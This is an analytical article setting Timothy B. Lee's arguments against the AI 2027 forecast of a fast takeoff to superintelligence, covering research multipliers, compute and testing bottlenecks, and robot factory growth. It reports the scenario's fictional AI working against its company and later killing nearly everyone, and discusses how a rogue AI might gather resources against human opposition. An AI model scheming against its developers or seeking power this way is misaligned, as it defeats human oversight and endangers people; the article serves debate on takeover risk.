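# Timothy B. Lee and AI 2027: would real-world bottlenecks slow the arrival of superintelligence?

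## What AI 2027 predicts and why its authors expect such speed

AI 2027 is a forecast in the form of a story, which a small group called the AI Futures Project published online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the group and led the work. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander redrafted it for a wide audience. AI 2027 predicts that once AI can write code better than any human, about a year of automated research will produce superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task), with a robot-run economy soon after. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that none of this can happen that fast, because experiments, factories, repairs, permits and adoption take time however clever the AI is.

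Lee and the AI 2027 team have mostly not debated each other directly. Lee responded to the scenario in May 2025 with *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, subtitled "We're not going to get a 'fast takeoff' in 2027". "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Lee wrote in that post that he was not attempting a full analysis of the scenario, and the rest of his case is spread across several other pieces. The AI 2027 team does not appear to have answered Lee by name, but it has replied to other critics who raised the same objections.

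### From coding to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain builds its models mainly to speed up AI research, so that each generation helps to make the next, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. AI 2027 tracks this loop with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone.

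| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a strong coder that needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies doing most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | The first superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
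| September 2027 | Agent-4, each copy better at AI research than any human | 50 |

In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Progress only quadruples, because coding is only one part of research and the other parts now limit the pace. Agent-3 lacks "research taste", a feel for which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, so the company spends the spring training it on whole research problems. By June most of the human staff can no longer contribute, but the best of them still do, and research would slow by half without any humans. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed.

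Also in September, OpenBrain's alignment researchers circulate a memo about signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The story splits into two branches in October 2027, when the memo leaks to the press and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" branch, the company carries on, has Agent-5 in November and reaches superintelligence in December. During 2028, the government gives Agent-5 special economic zones to fill with factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. That branch ends in 2030 with the AI killing nearly everyone. In the other branch, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

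### What the multiplier means

With a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work produces the algorithmic progress that would otherwise take a week and a half. With a multiplier of 10, a year of progress takes about five weeks.

Total AI progress speeds up by less than algorithmic progress does, because computing power ("compute") keeps growing at its old pace. AI 2027 attributes about half of ordinary progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. If a normal year brings one unit of progress, a year with a multiplier of 10 brings 10 × 0.5 units from algorithms plus 0.5 from compute, or 5.5 units. AI 2027 rounds this to a fivefold speed-up.

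A high multiplier also doesn't remove the limit on how many improvements are possible. If human researchers would take five to ten years to exhaust them, AI with a multiplier of 100 would do so in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, turned multipliers into dates by estimating how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed stock of chips, then dividing by the multiplier, which rises along the way. The original scenario text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a worked example for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. Humans alone would need about 3.5 years. A constant multiplier of 5 would cut this to a little over eight months, and a constant 25 to less than two. Since the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 during the step, the step would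 take about four months.

The forecasts for the later steps are much bolder. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that getting from the superhuman researcher to one vastly better than any human would take 19 years of human work, and that getting from there to general superintelligence would take another 95. But they expect AI to speed up research 25-fold at the start of the first step, 250-fold by its end and 2,000-fold by the end of the second, which cuts the two steps to under four months and about two months. Across all the steps, nearly 120 years of research fit into about ten months. Their full simulation, which starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, gives a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence.

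That median is very uncertain. The 80 percent interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The story's pace also didn't come from this calculation. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that the takeoff forecast came late in the project, when changing the story's dates would have meant a great deal of rewriting. He said it helped to space the milestones but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning.

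### Why factories do not slow the first stage

The best argument for AI 2027's speed concerns the order of events. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) divides the obstacles sceptics raise into those that slow AI progress itself, chiefly a shortage of compute, and those that slow automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. If both kinds apply at the same time, slightly better AI automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, which then allows slightly better AI. This cycle repeats, and the takeoff lasts decades.

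Alexander answers that the loop can bypass the economy. Cleverer researchers get more out of the chips they already have. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a better algorithm can also be used almost immediately, while a better chip must first be mass-produced. The takeoff can therefore happen inside existing data centres, without building permits or new assembly lines. It hardly needs customers either, since Alexander expects the companies to release few new models while it lasts and to spend the resources on going faster instead. It ends with superintelligences in a data centre, "in a world which is otherwise unchanged". Physical industry becomes a problem only then, when there is superintelligence to solve it rather than the slightly improved AI of the long loop.

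If this is right, much of the sceptical evidence doesn't count against the forecast, because slow factories and cautious corporate buyers in 2027 would be compatible with it. But the fast stage does depend on computers and data that somebody has to build or buy beforehand, and AI 2027 includes this. In the scenario, OpenBrain's computers draw six gigawatts of power by 2026, and in January 2027 the company is paying billions of dollars for people to record themselves doing long tasks. The authors claim that the computers and data in place by 2027 would be enough.

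### Would research run short of computing power?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, because they do so by training models. If a laboratory had a thousand times more researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting for chips. This is the most serious objection to the data-centre argument, because it applies inside the data centre. Alexander grants that the objection is directionally correct, and Kokotajlo and Lifland account for it in their estimates. They assume that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but AI research overall only 5 times faster.

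They get to 5 by listing what fast coding would let a company do with the same chips. It could put the whole cluster behind its most promising project, since the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one ended (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times). It could run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs beforehand and stop failing runs early (another 1.2 to 2), and test more in each run (1.1 to 1.5). Identical copies would share blind spots, which might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Multiplying these guesses gives about 5.8.

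For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with speed of thought. If every researcher thought 30 times faster with the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them working at 60 percent of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for leading companies, whose research depends more on compute, and to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 0.22 gives a speedup of roughly 7. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and cut the result by about half for lack of diversity, which gave a total speedup of 26.

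A second method gave nearly the same figure. An earlier survey had asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Adjusting that average to cover algorithms alone and to make every copy as good as the best researcher raises it to 24, close to the 25 used in the forecast.

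The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from eight of the authors' friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Everything else rests on a few people's guesses about a situation none of them had seen. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the polls are informal and merely better than nothing. A third method, multiplying a longer list of separate gains, gave 417, and they set it aside because it felt too high. If every multiplier were a fifth as large, the ten months above would become about four years. The authors allow for roughly that, since they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster.

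Above the human level, the forecast depends almost entirely on research taste. The eight friends' median answer was that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed with its median researchers. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that this advantage levels off among the best humans, so they extend it beyond the human range. They apply the factor of 3.25 twice more, for a combined factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

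Other forecasters doubt that the returns hold up so well. They disagree about *r*, the number of times the AIs' own research ability doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Improvements come faster and faster if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, who published an economic model of takeoff in 2023, had guessed 2 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing about a model from the research group Epoch AI, think *r* is near or below 1 once one counts the need for experiments and data, in which case software would become less than ten times more efficient before the acceleration ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that such estimates mostly measure how much less compute new methods need to reproduce old abilities, and give too little weight to abilities that the old methods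 could not have reached with any amount of compute. That is a fair point, but they concede that gains of this second kind are much harder to measure.

### Amdahl's law

Steve Newman (2025) makes a related criticism of the forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, using a rule from computer engineering. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If one task takes up 10 percent of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can go at most ten times faster.

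Kokotajlo usually answers that the model already includes the bottlenecks and would be even faster without them, as Alexander (2025) reports in *Introducing AI 2027*. He told Newman much the same, while stressing how uncertain he was. In the *Takeoff Forecast*, he and Lifland reply more fully that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. If experiments fill half of a researcher's time and an AI carries them out no faster than a human, the law would cap the speed-up at 2. But if the AI chose experiments so much better that the company learned four times as much from each one, progress would be four times as fast on an unchanged schedule.

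The logic holds, but it does not establish that choices four times better, let alone a hundred times better, exist, so the dispute returns to research taste. In a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman conceded that he had misread the authors' definition of a superhuman AI researcher. They meant an AI that does the whole job of the best human researcher at 30 times the speed, which leaves no human-speed task to slow the work. Newman still found the very high multipliers hard to accept, but added that his intuition might be wrong.

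### What the authors claimed about dates

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is the one Kokotajlo considered most likely for the arrival of superintelligence. His median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late, was 2027 when the project began but had moved to 2028 before publication. He explained in a comment on *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that by then it was too late to rewrite the whole story so that it happened a year later. The authors stated in the first footnote on the scenario's front page that their medians were somewhat later than the events depicted.

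His co-authors were more cautious. The April 2025 text that Manuel reposted gives the authors' medians for the superhuman coder, only the first milestone, as 2028 to 2030. Alexander wrote at the launch that he and other members of the team had medians for the intelligence explosion in the later 2020s or early 2030s and expected automation to go more slowly. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures they thought possible. The team has since revised its forecasts.

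A late start would therefore not settle the argument in Lee's favour. The superhuman coder could arrive in 2030 and superintelligence could still follow within a year or two, which is the part he finds implausible. But if the superhuman coder took longer to arrive, the authors would expect the steps after it to take longer too, because the delay would suggest that such steps are hard.

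## Lee's argument that intelligence cannot replace experiments and resources

In his post of 1 May 2025, Lee called the predictions in AI 2027 unconvincing and recommended three articles on the modest pace of AI progress. Most of the post is behind a paywall, but he explains his reasons more fully in essays about other people's claims.

The most complete of these is *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee's September 2025 review in Understanding AI of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. Lee does not discuss AI 2027 in the review, and Yudkowsky and Soares make bolder claims than the AI 2027 team does. They guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. In AI 2027, the superintelligence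 needs about a year to build up its factories, so some of Lee's objections to the book are weaker against the scenario.

Lee divides the book's case into three steps: people are on the way to building superhuman AI, such AI will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure it uses that power well. He doesn't know when the first will happen, but expects enough progress within a decade to take the question seriously. He also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that training cannot make a complex AI predictably obedient. He objects to the second step, especially the idea that AI would gain this power within months.

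### Why Lee thinks ideas need testing

Lee made the same objection in November 2023, in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He took it from Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials while looking for a light-bulb filament and called genius 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration. Lee was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagines an AI that designs microscopic robots, makes them in secret and spreads them across the globe. Lee wrote that if such machines are possible at all, developing them would take years of trial and error and probably require equipment as complex as the machines that make advanced chips.

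When Lee raised this in an interview, Bostrom agreed that testing was a challenge. But he thought a smarter designer would look for a structure that works even if some measurements are uncertain, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Lee answered that a good idea is still only the first 1 percent of an invention. That answer is weak because Edison's percentages were a quip. Edison's long search also supports Bostrom's view, since a better theory of materials might have told him which of the 1,600 materials to skip.

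A second argument in the essay has held up less well. Lee suspected that on many tasks AI would level off near human performance once it had absorbed what people know, just as a physics student who reaches the frontier after 20 textbooks gains little from another 180. AI has since solved mathematical problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve, although mathematics is a special case because checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory.

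In the comments on the essay, a reader objected that computers are very good at perspiration, since they are fast and never tire. Lee replied that he meant physical work. A million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would design a rocket much faster than a human team could, he wrote, but somebody would still have to build and test it.

Another reader replied that engineers test rockets only because they cannot yet simulate them well enough. Lee answered that nobody will ever simulate a launch atom by atom. Every simulation depends on simplifying assumptions, which engineers have to check against a real launch. The real rocket may also differ from the simulated one, for instance if a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part. Lee accepted that more computing power would allow fewer physical tests but denied that it would ever remove the need for them.

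The reader pointed out that engineers get new skyscraper designs right the first time, using existing models and data rather than prototypes. The reader added that a superintelligence could still run some tests, as long as it needed few of them and ran them quickly. This second point is a good one, because the number of tests could fall a very long way without reaching zero. The skyscraper example is less helpful, because engineers can trust models that have been tested against generations of earlier buildings, and a new kind of organism or machine has no such record.

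In his 2025 review, Lee added an argument drawn from the book itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI instead of crafting it, so they cannot foresee what it will want. They compare this to evolution, which produced the peacock's tail, a result that even a very intelligent observer could not have predicted. Lee agrees, and asks why a superintelligence should then find living things easy to redesign. He thinks organisms, battles and elections are also too complex to predict, so anyone who wants to change them has to try something in the real world and see what happens.

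Lee has found a real tension in the book, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. Readers of the review pointed out that an AI could be far from perfect at prediction and still do much better than people. One added that fast control can make up for poor prediction, as in a fusion reactor, where fairly simple control systems hold chaotic hot plasma in place by reacting quickly. That works when the system being controlled also responds quickly. Plasma gives feedback within milliseconds, but a patient or a crop may take months.

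Some specialists share Lee's doubts about biology. In the discussion around *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against a hostile review, one critic reported that all the biologists they had asked were extremely sceptical that the bioengineering in such stories could work without many rounds of slow experiments. This was an informal poll of unnamed people, much like the polls behind AI 2027's multipliers.

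### How much faster thinking is worth

Suppose a human team spends 50 weeks of a project thinking and 50 weeks testing. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in half a week, but if the tests still took 50 weeks, the project would go only about twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with physical tests as the part that doesn't speed up. If the AI also chose its tests well enough to need only half as many, the project would go nearly four times as fast.

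| | Weeks of thinking | Weeks of testing | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| AI thinks 100 times faster | 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| It also needs half the testing | 0.5 | 25 | 25.5 | 3.9 |
| It needs a tenth of the testing | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 18 |
| It needs a hundredth of the testing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 |

Such an AI could also do much more thinking than the human team did. If halving the tests required ten times as much thought, the thinking would still take only 5 weeks, and the project would take 30 weeks instead of 100.

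Yudkowsky and Soares accept the logic of the second row. On the book's website, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast. They concede that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much the time in the testing column can shrink. Lee sees limited room for this, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large reduction.

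### Ways to need fewer tests

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to substitute thought for experiments. Sometimes earlier observations already contain the answer, and sometimes a simulation is enough, as when an AI learns to control a robot without using a real one. A researcher can replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, rough ones in parallel, or run several experiments at once and separate the results afterwards. An AI might also be able to speed up the apparatus, for example by ordering one bacterium with the genes to make a hundred drugs instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory. An engineer who is unsure which of ten theories is right can build a device that works under any of them.

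Good scientists already do most of these things, which makes the list plausible, but it is unclear how much they would help. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of people working steadily on their own bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years, which shows how suddenly testing can speed up. But those improvements took most of the project's 13 years to arrive.

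Their other main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers confirmed it during a solar eclipse in 1919, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. The example shows how much one person can learn from old data, but it is about as favourable a case as they could have chosen, since a planet's orbit follows simple laws and astronomers had measured Mercury's for a long time. A living cell, by contrast, has thousands of interacting parts, and much of the data needed to understand it may not exist yet.

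The AI 2027 team answers such objections more generally in AI Futures' reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in the next two to ten years, and that the resulting models would be so capable that present calculations about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. This is a reasonable reply to someone who says that AI will never manage a certain task, but it is less effective against Lee, whose objection is about how long progress would take. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that even very intelligent minds would sometimes have to wait for results.

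AI 2027 sets the first stage of takeoff inside data centres, so the need to test rockets and drugs would slow what superintelligence could do after it arrived rather than delay its arrival.

### Years of progress per year

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, proposes a way to measure that second stage in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). She starts with the average pace of progress over the past 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI takes over all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace the fields would make in each calendar year.

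In what Cotra calls a fast takeoff, AI improves itself until it is far beyond human level, while physical technology barely changes. It then needs only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a "slow" takeoff, AI progress accelerates only as machines also take over the physical industries AI depends on, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI could destroy humanity expect no takeoff at all, and think automating research would only speed up progress modestly or keep it from slowing down.

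In the table above, halving the testing needed would give about four years of progress per year. A century of progress per year would require cutting tests from 50 weeks to half a week, as in the last row. Lee has not given such a figure in his essays on superintelligence, but his argument implies one much closer to four than to a hundred.

The table follows a single project, so it leaves out an important possibility, which is running many projects in parallel. If somebody first built, equipped and staffed enough laboratories, AI could run thousands of projects at once, and a whole field could then advance faster than any single project in it.

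### Testing in laboratories and clinics

AI may be moving science towards the second row of the table, where thinking is quick and testing takes nearly all the time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

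This fits Lee's view of current AI, although it is one company's expectation and not a measurement. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence. Untested ideas may pile up only because AI produces them faster than anyone can sort them, and a researcher with much better judgement would discard most of them and test the few likely to work. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more modestly that even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing past results with competing hypotheses on a scale that no single scientist could match.

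Drug development shows the limits of better design. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but it has still had to test the drug in clinical trials. Phase 3 trials, the last large trials before a company applies for approval, often take years. Designing drugs faster could not shorten these trials much, since doctors have to wait to see how patients do. Better design could still save time by sending fewer bad drugs into trials, because a failed trial can take as long as a successful one.

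However, drug trials are close to the most favorable example for Lee's argument. They are slow partly because they must protect patients, whereas engineers can break as many prototype robots as they can afford. Tests of machines and production lines are more relevant to AI 2027's robot factories, and they should be easier to repeat and run in parallel.

### Rivals, resources and the second-best AI

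The rest of Lee's argument concerns power. He thinks chess has misled people about how much intelligence can achieve. In 2023 the leading chess program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3545, and the best human, Magnus Carlsen, had a rating of 2839. By the standard rating formula, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games against Stockfish. But chess players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a computer to look dozens of moves ahead, and both sides start with equal forces, so a small advantage in skill can be decisive. In a war, a general has to guess what the enemy is doing and may have a much smaller army.

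One reader of the 2023 essay answered that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, beats almost all humans at StarCraft, a war game in which players cannot see everything. AI can evidently overcome the problem of hidden information. But as in chess, a program can practise StarCraft by playing huge numbers of games against copies of itself. Nobody can rehearse a real war that way, so the difficulty of testing remains.

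Lee also points out that a person can avoid losing to a chess program by running another copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. He expects that people could use other AIs to defend themselves against a superintelligence in a similar way. He thinks the first superhuman AI will probably be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and that rival companies will catch up within months. A rogue AI would then have to outwit humans advised by the second-best AI.

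Several readers of Lee's review doubted that the second-best AI would be on humanity's side, because an AI able to compete with the best one would be dangerous for the same reasons. Lee replies that companies will probably still be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Max Harms's objection that several equally powerful AIs would increase the danger, because competition leaves less room for error and less effort for safety.

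A bigger problem with using this argument against AI 2027 is that it works only if takeoff is slow, so Lee cannot use it to show that takeoff will be slow. A rival a few months behind is close only if progress is fairly slow. At a multiplier of 50, three months would bring more than 12 years of ordinary algorithmic progress, though the real gap might be smaller because the rival would be speeding up too. Cotra makes the same point about weapons, saying that a six-month lead in AI could be decisive if it meant a lead of centuries in military technology.

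His point about resources depends less on takeoff speed. A rogue AI would start with far less money, equipment and authority than governments and large companies. Lee notes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War without gaining political power, because only governments could supply what their ideas required. In comments on another of his 2023 essays, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers trying to raise an army. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to know what the factory was for. Its human recruits would become suspicious. On a remote island, it would first have to build ports and airports, which could take years.

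Those obstacles mostly apply to an AI that acts against the wishes of the people in charge. In AI 2027's race branch, the government trusts Agent-5 and gives it special economic zones for its factories. Lee agreed in the same comments that putting AI in charge of everything would be dangerous, and said people should avoid it. Mowshowitz thinks they probably will do it anyway, without the AI even having to ask. A cooperative government could waive the permits and supply the money, but the AI would still need human workers or equally capable robots to build the factories.

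## How quickly robots could replace human labour

In AI 2027, the superintelligence relies on human workers first and on robots later. In the race branch, officials waive red tape in special economic zones, where AI acts as central planner. China sets up its own zones too. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 uses their phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell them where each part goes, so they need no experience building factories. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, so output reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

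In the branch of AI 2027 where OpenBrain slows down, the company starts buying car plants in February 2028. It is worth $10 trillion by then, so a fraction of a percent of its shares covers the cost. American plants make about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the story, output is forecast to reach a million robots a month by mid-2028.

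That number is less extraordinary than it sounds. It includes driverless vehicles and assembly-line machines as well as humanoids, and Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners. The bolder claim is that by May 2028 the new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement.

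### Wartime production at five times the speed

The AI 2027 team based this pace on the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks. They guessed that a million superintelligences could run such a conversion about five times as fast.

In the wartime data that Denain and Rivière collected, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, and a tenfold increase at that rate takes 27 months. Synthetic rubber output grew 4.65-fold a year, which gives 18 months. At five times the speed, a tenfold increase would take between three and a half and five and a half months. In the story, robot production rises from 100,000 a month to a million in about that time, although OpenBrain also has to convert its first plants in the same period. The forecast is therefore roughly wartime growth sped up fivefold, and its accuracy depends on whether that speedup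 is realistic.

Kokotajlo explained that figure in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The best industrialists build much faster than ordinary factory managers, so he sees no sign that people are near a limit. He reasons that if Elon Musk can build twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. AI 2027 argues for superhuman research taste in the same way, and both arguments are weak because the gap between good and great performers doesn't show how much further improvement is possible. In manufacturing, it doesn't show how much of the remaining time better management could save. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles. A fivefold speed-up would leave about two months to order, install and test the machines.

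Rodriguez objected that companies often fail to do profitable things quickly because of lobbying, regulation and because people are slow to learn new technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would slow the build-out "enormously", and said that was why the build-out takes a whole year in the scenario. He argued that wartime factories faced similar obstacles, so the historical growth rates already include them. This is a good answer if governments act as they did in wartime, when they could redirect entire industries, but wartime growth rates are a poor guide to how long a robot factory would wait for permits in peacetime.

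Kokotajlo expects rivalry with China to create the wartime conditions. If China built an army of self-replicating robots and the United States did not, he argues, the United States would lose any later war, so both sides would put speed ahead of permits and caution. Their own superintelligences would explain this to any leaders who failed to see it. Investors would also push for speed, because AI would already have made them rich. He said international regulation could slow the build-out, but he didn't expect any. He still hopes the two countries will make a deal instead of racing.

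Rivalry could remove the legal delays, but many of the physical ones would remain. Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, with ordinary human managers in charge and no help from the robots themselves. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world currently makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

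Labour would be less of a problem, which helps Kokotajlo's case. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. But AI 2027 needs this to happen in a year or less, while Denain and Rivière expect it to take about three years.

In the longer run, AI 2027 expects a fully automated zone to double in size in about a year. It points out that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tons. This comparison is too generous, because the factory relies on parts and metal from other factories and mines, which a self-sufficient robot economy would also have to copy. Kokotajlo's upper limit is a doubling every few weeks, which he thinks is possible in principle because grass grows that fast on sunlight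 and a little water. Grass shows that physics allows such growth, but not how long it would take to design the machines.

### The debate over self-sufficient AI

In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Lee and Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. She did not co-write AI 2027, but she also expects fast change. They discussed what she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. If a plague killed every human, for example, these machines would have to keep the power stations running, mine quartz and turn it into new chips.

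Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

Self-sufficiency is much harder to achieve than the early robot economy in AI 2027, which employs people and buys whatever it cannot make. The zones could therefore produce a million robots a month even if Lee is right about the 50 years. He also accepts that AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. Agent-5 builds its factories in nearly the same way. Lee thinks running a society like this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse to live that way.

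### Hands and durability

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. He doesn't think such a prototype is close. Robots can already dance, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force, and human hands have far better touch sensors than robots do. Clara Collier, the moderator, brought up an essay in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record the data a robot would need to learn human touch.

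Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If so, better AI would make the existing robots useful straight away. The company Physical Intelligence has provided some evidence for this by getting robots with simple grippers to do high-precision tasks. Lee himself said that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could manage most tasks, perhaps after people fitted machines with bigger knobs.

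His point about durability is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Factories making a million robots a month would sustain a working fleet of only about 230,000 if each robot lasted a week, but 60 million if each lasted five years.

The robots' usefulness would depend heavily on how easy they were to repair. If all 60 million broke down once a week but a worker could fix each one in an hour, 1.5 million people working 40-hour weeks could keep the fleet running. Robots might eventually do that work too. But if every repair meant sending the robot back to the factory, as in Lee's example of a worn-out elbow motor, the fleet would be useless for most purposes.

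Lee added that a steel finger can't heal from a cut as a human one does, and that engineers may need a completely different kind of technology to match this. He compared robots to aeroplanes, which still cannot land on a branch as birds can. Kokotajlo made the same comparison in his interview, but stressed that planes are extremely useful even though they cannot repair themselves as birds do. A robot economy could rely on robots that don't heal if human mechanics fixed them, but self-sufficient AI would need machines to do the repairs.

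Cotra replied that AI might skip the humanoid stage. A superintelligence in a data centre could direct people and robots in biology laboratories until they produced small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Such machines might be more energy-efficient than steel robots, and nobody would have to assemble them one by one. Lee agreed that enough smart AI would probably find something that worked, but thought it might take decades. Cotra's route avoids the slow growth of robot factories but depends on the kind of biological research that Lee expects to take a long time, so it returns to their disagreement over how far intelligence can replace experiments.

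### How fast humanoid production is growing

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate robot production, as people do for solar panels, once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it has started, but he objected that nobody could predict when the robots would become durable enough.

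Cotra started from an output of 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Reaching 100 million a year would take a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings.

| Output at the start | Doublings to reach 100 million a year | Years at one doubling a year | Years at two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a year | 13.3 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| 60,000 a year | 10.7 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 million a month | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

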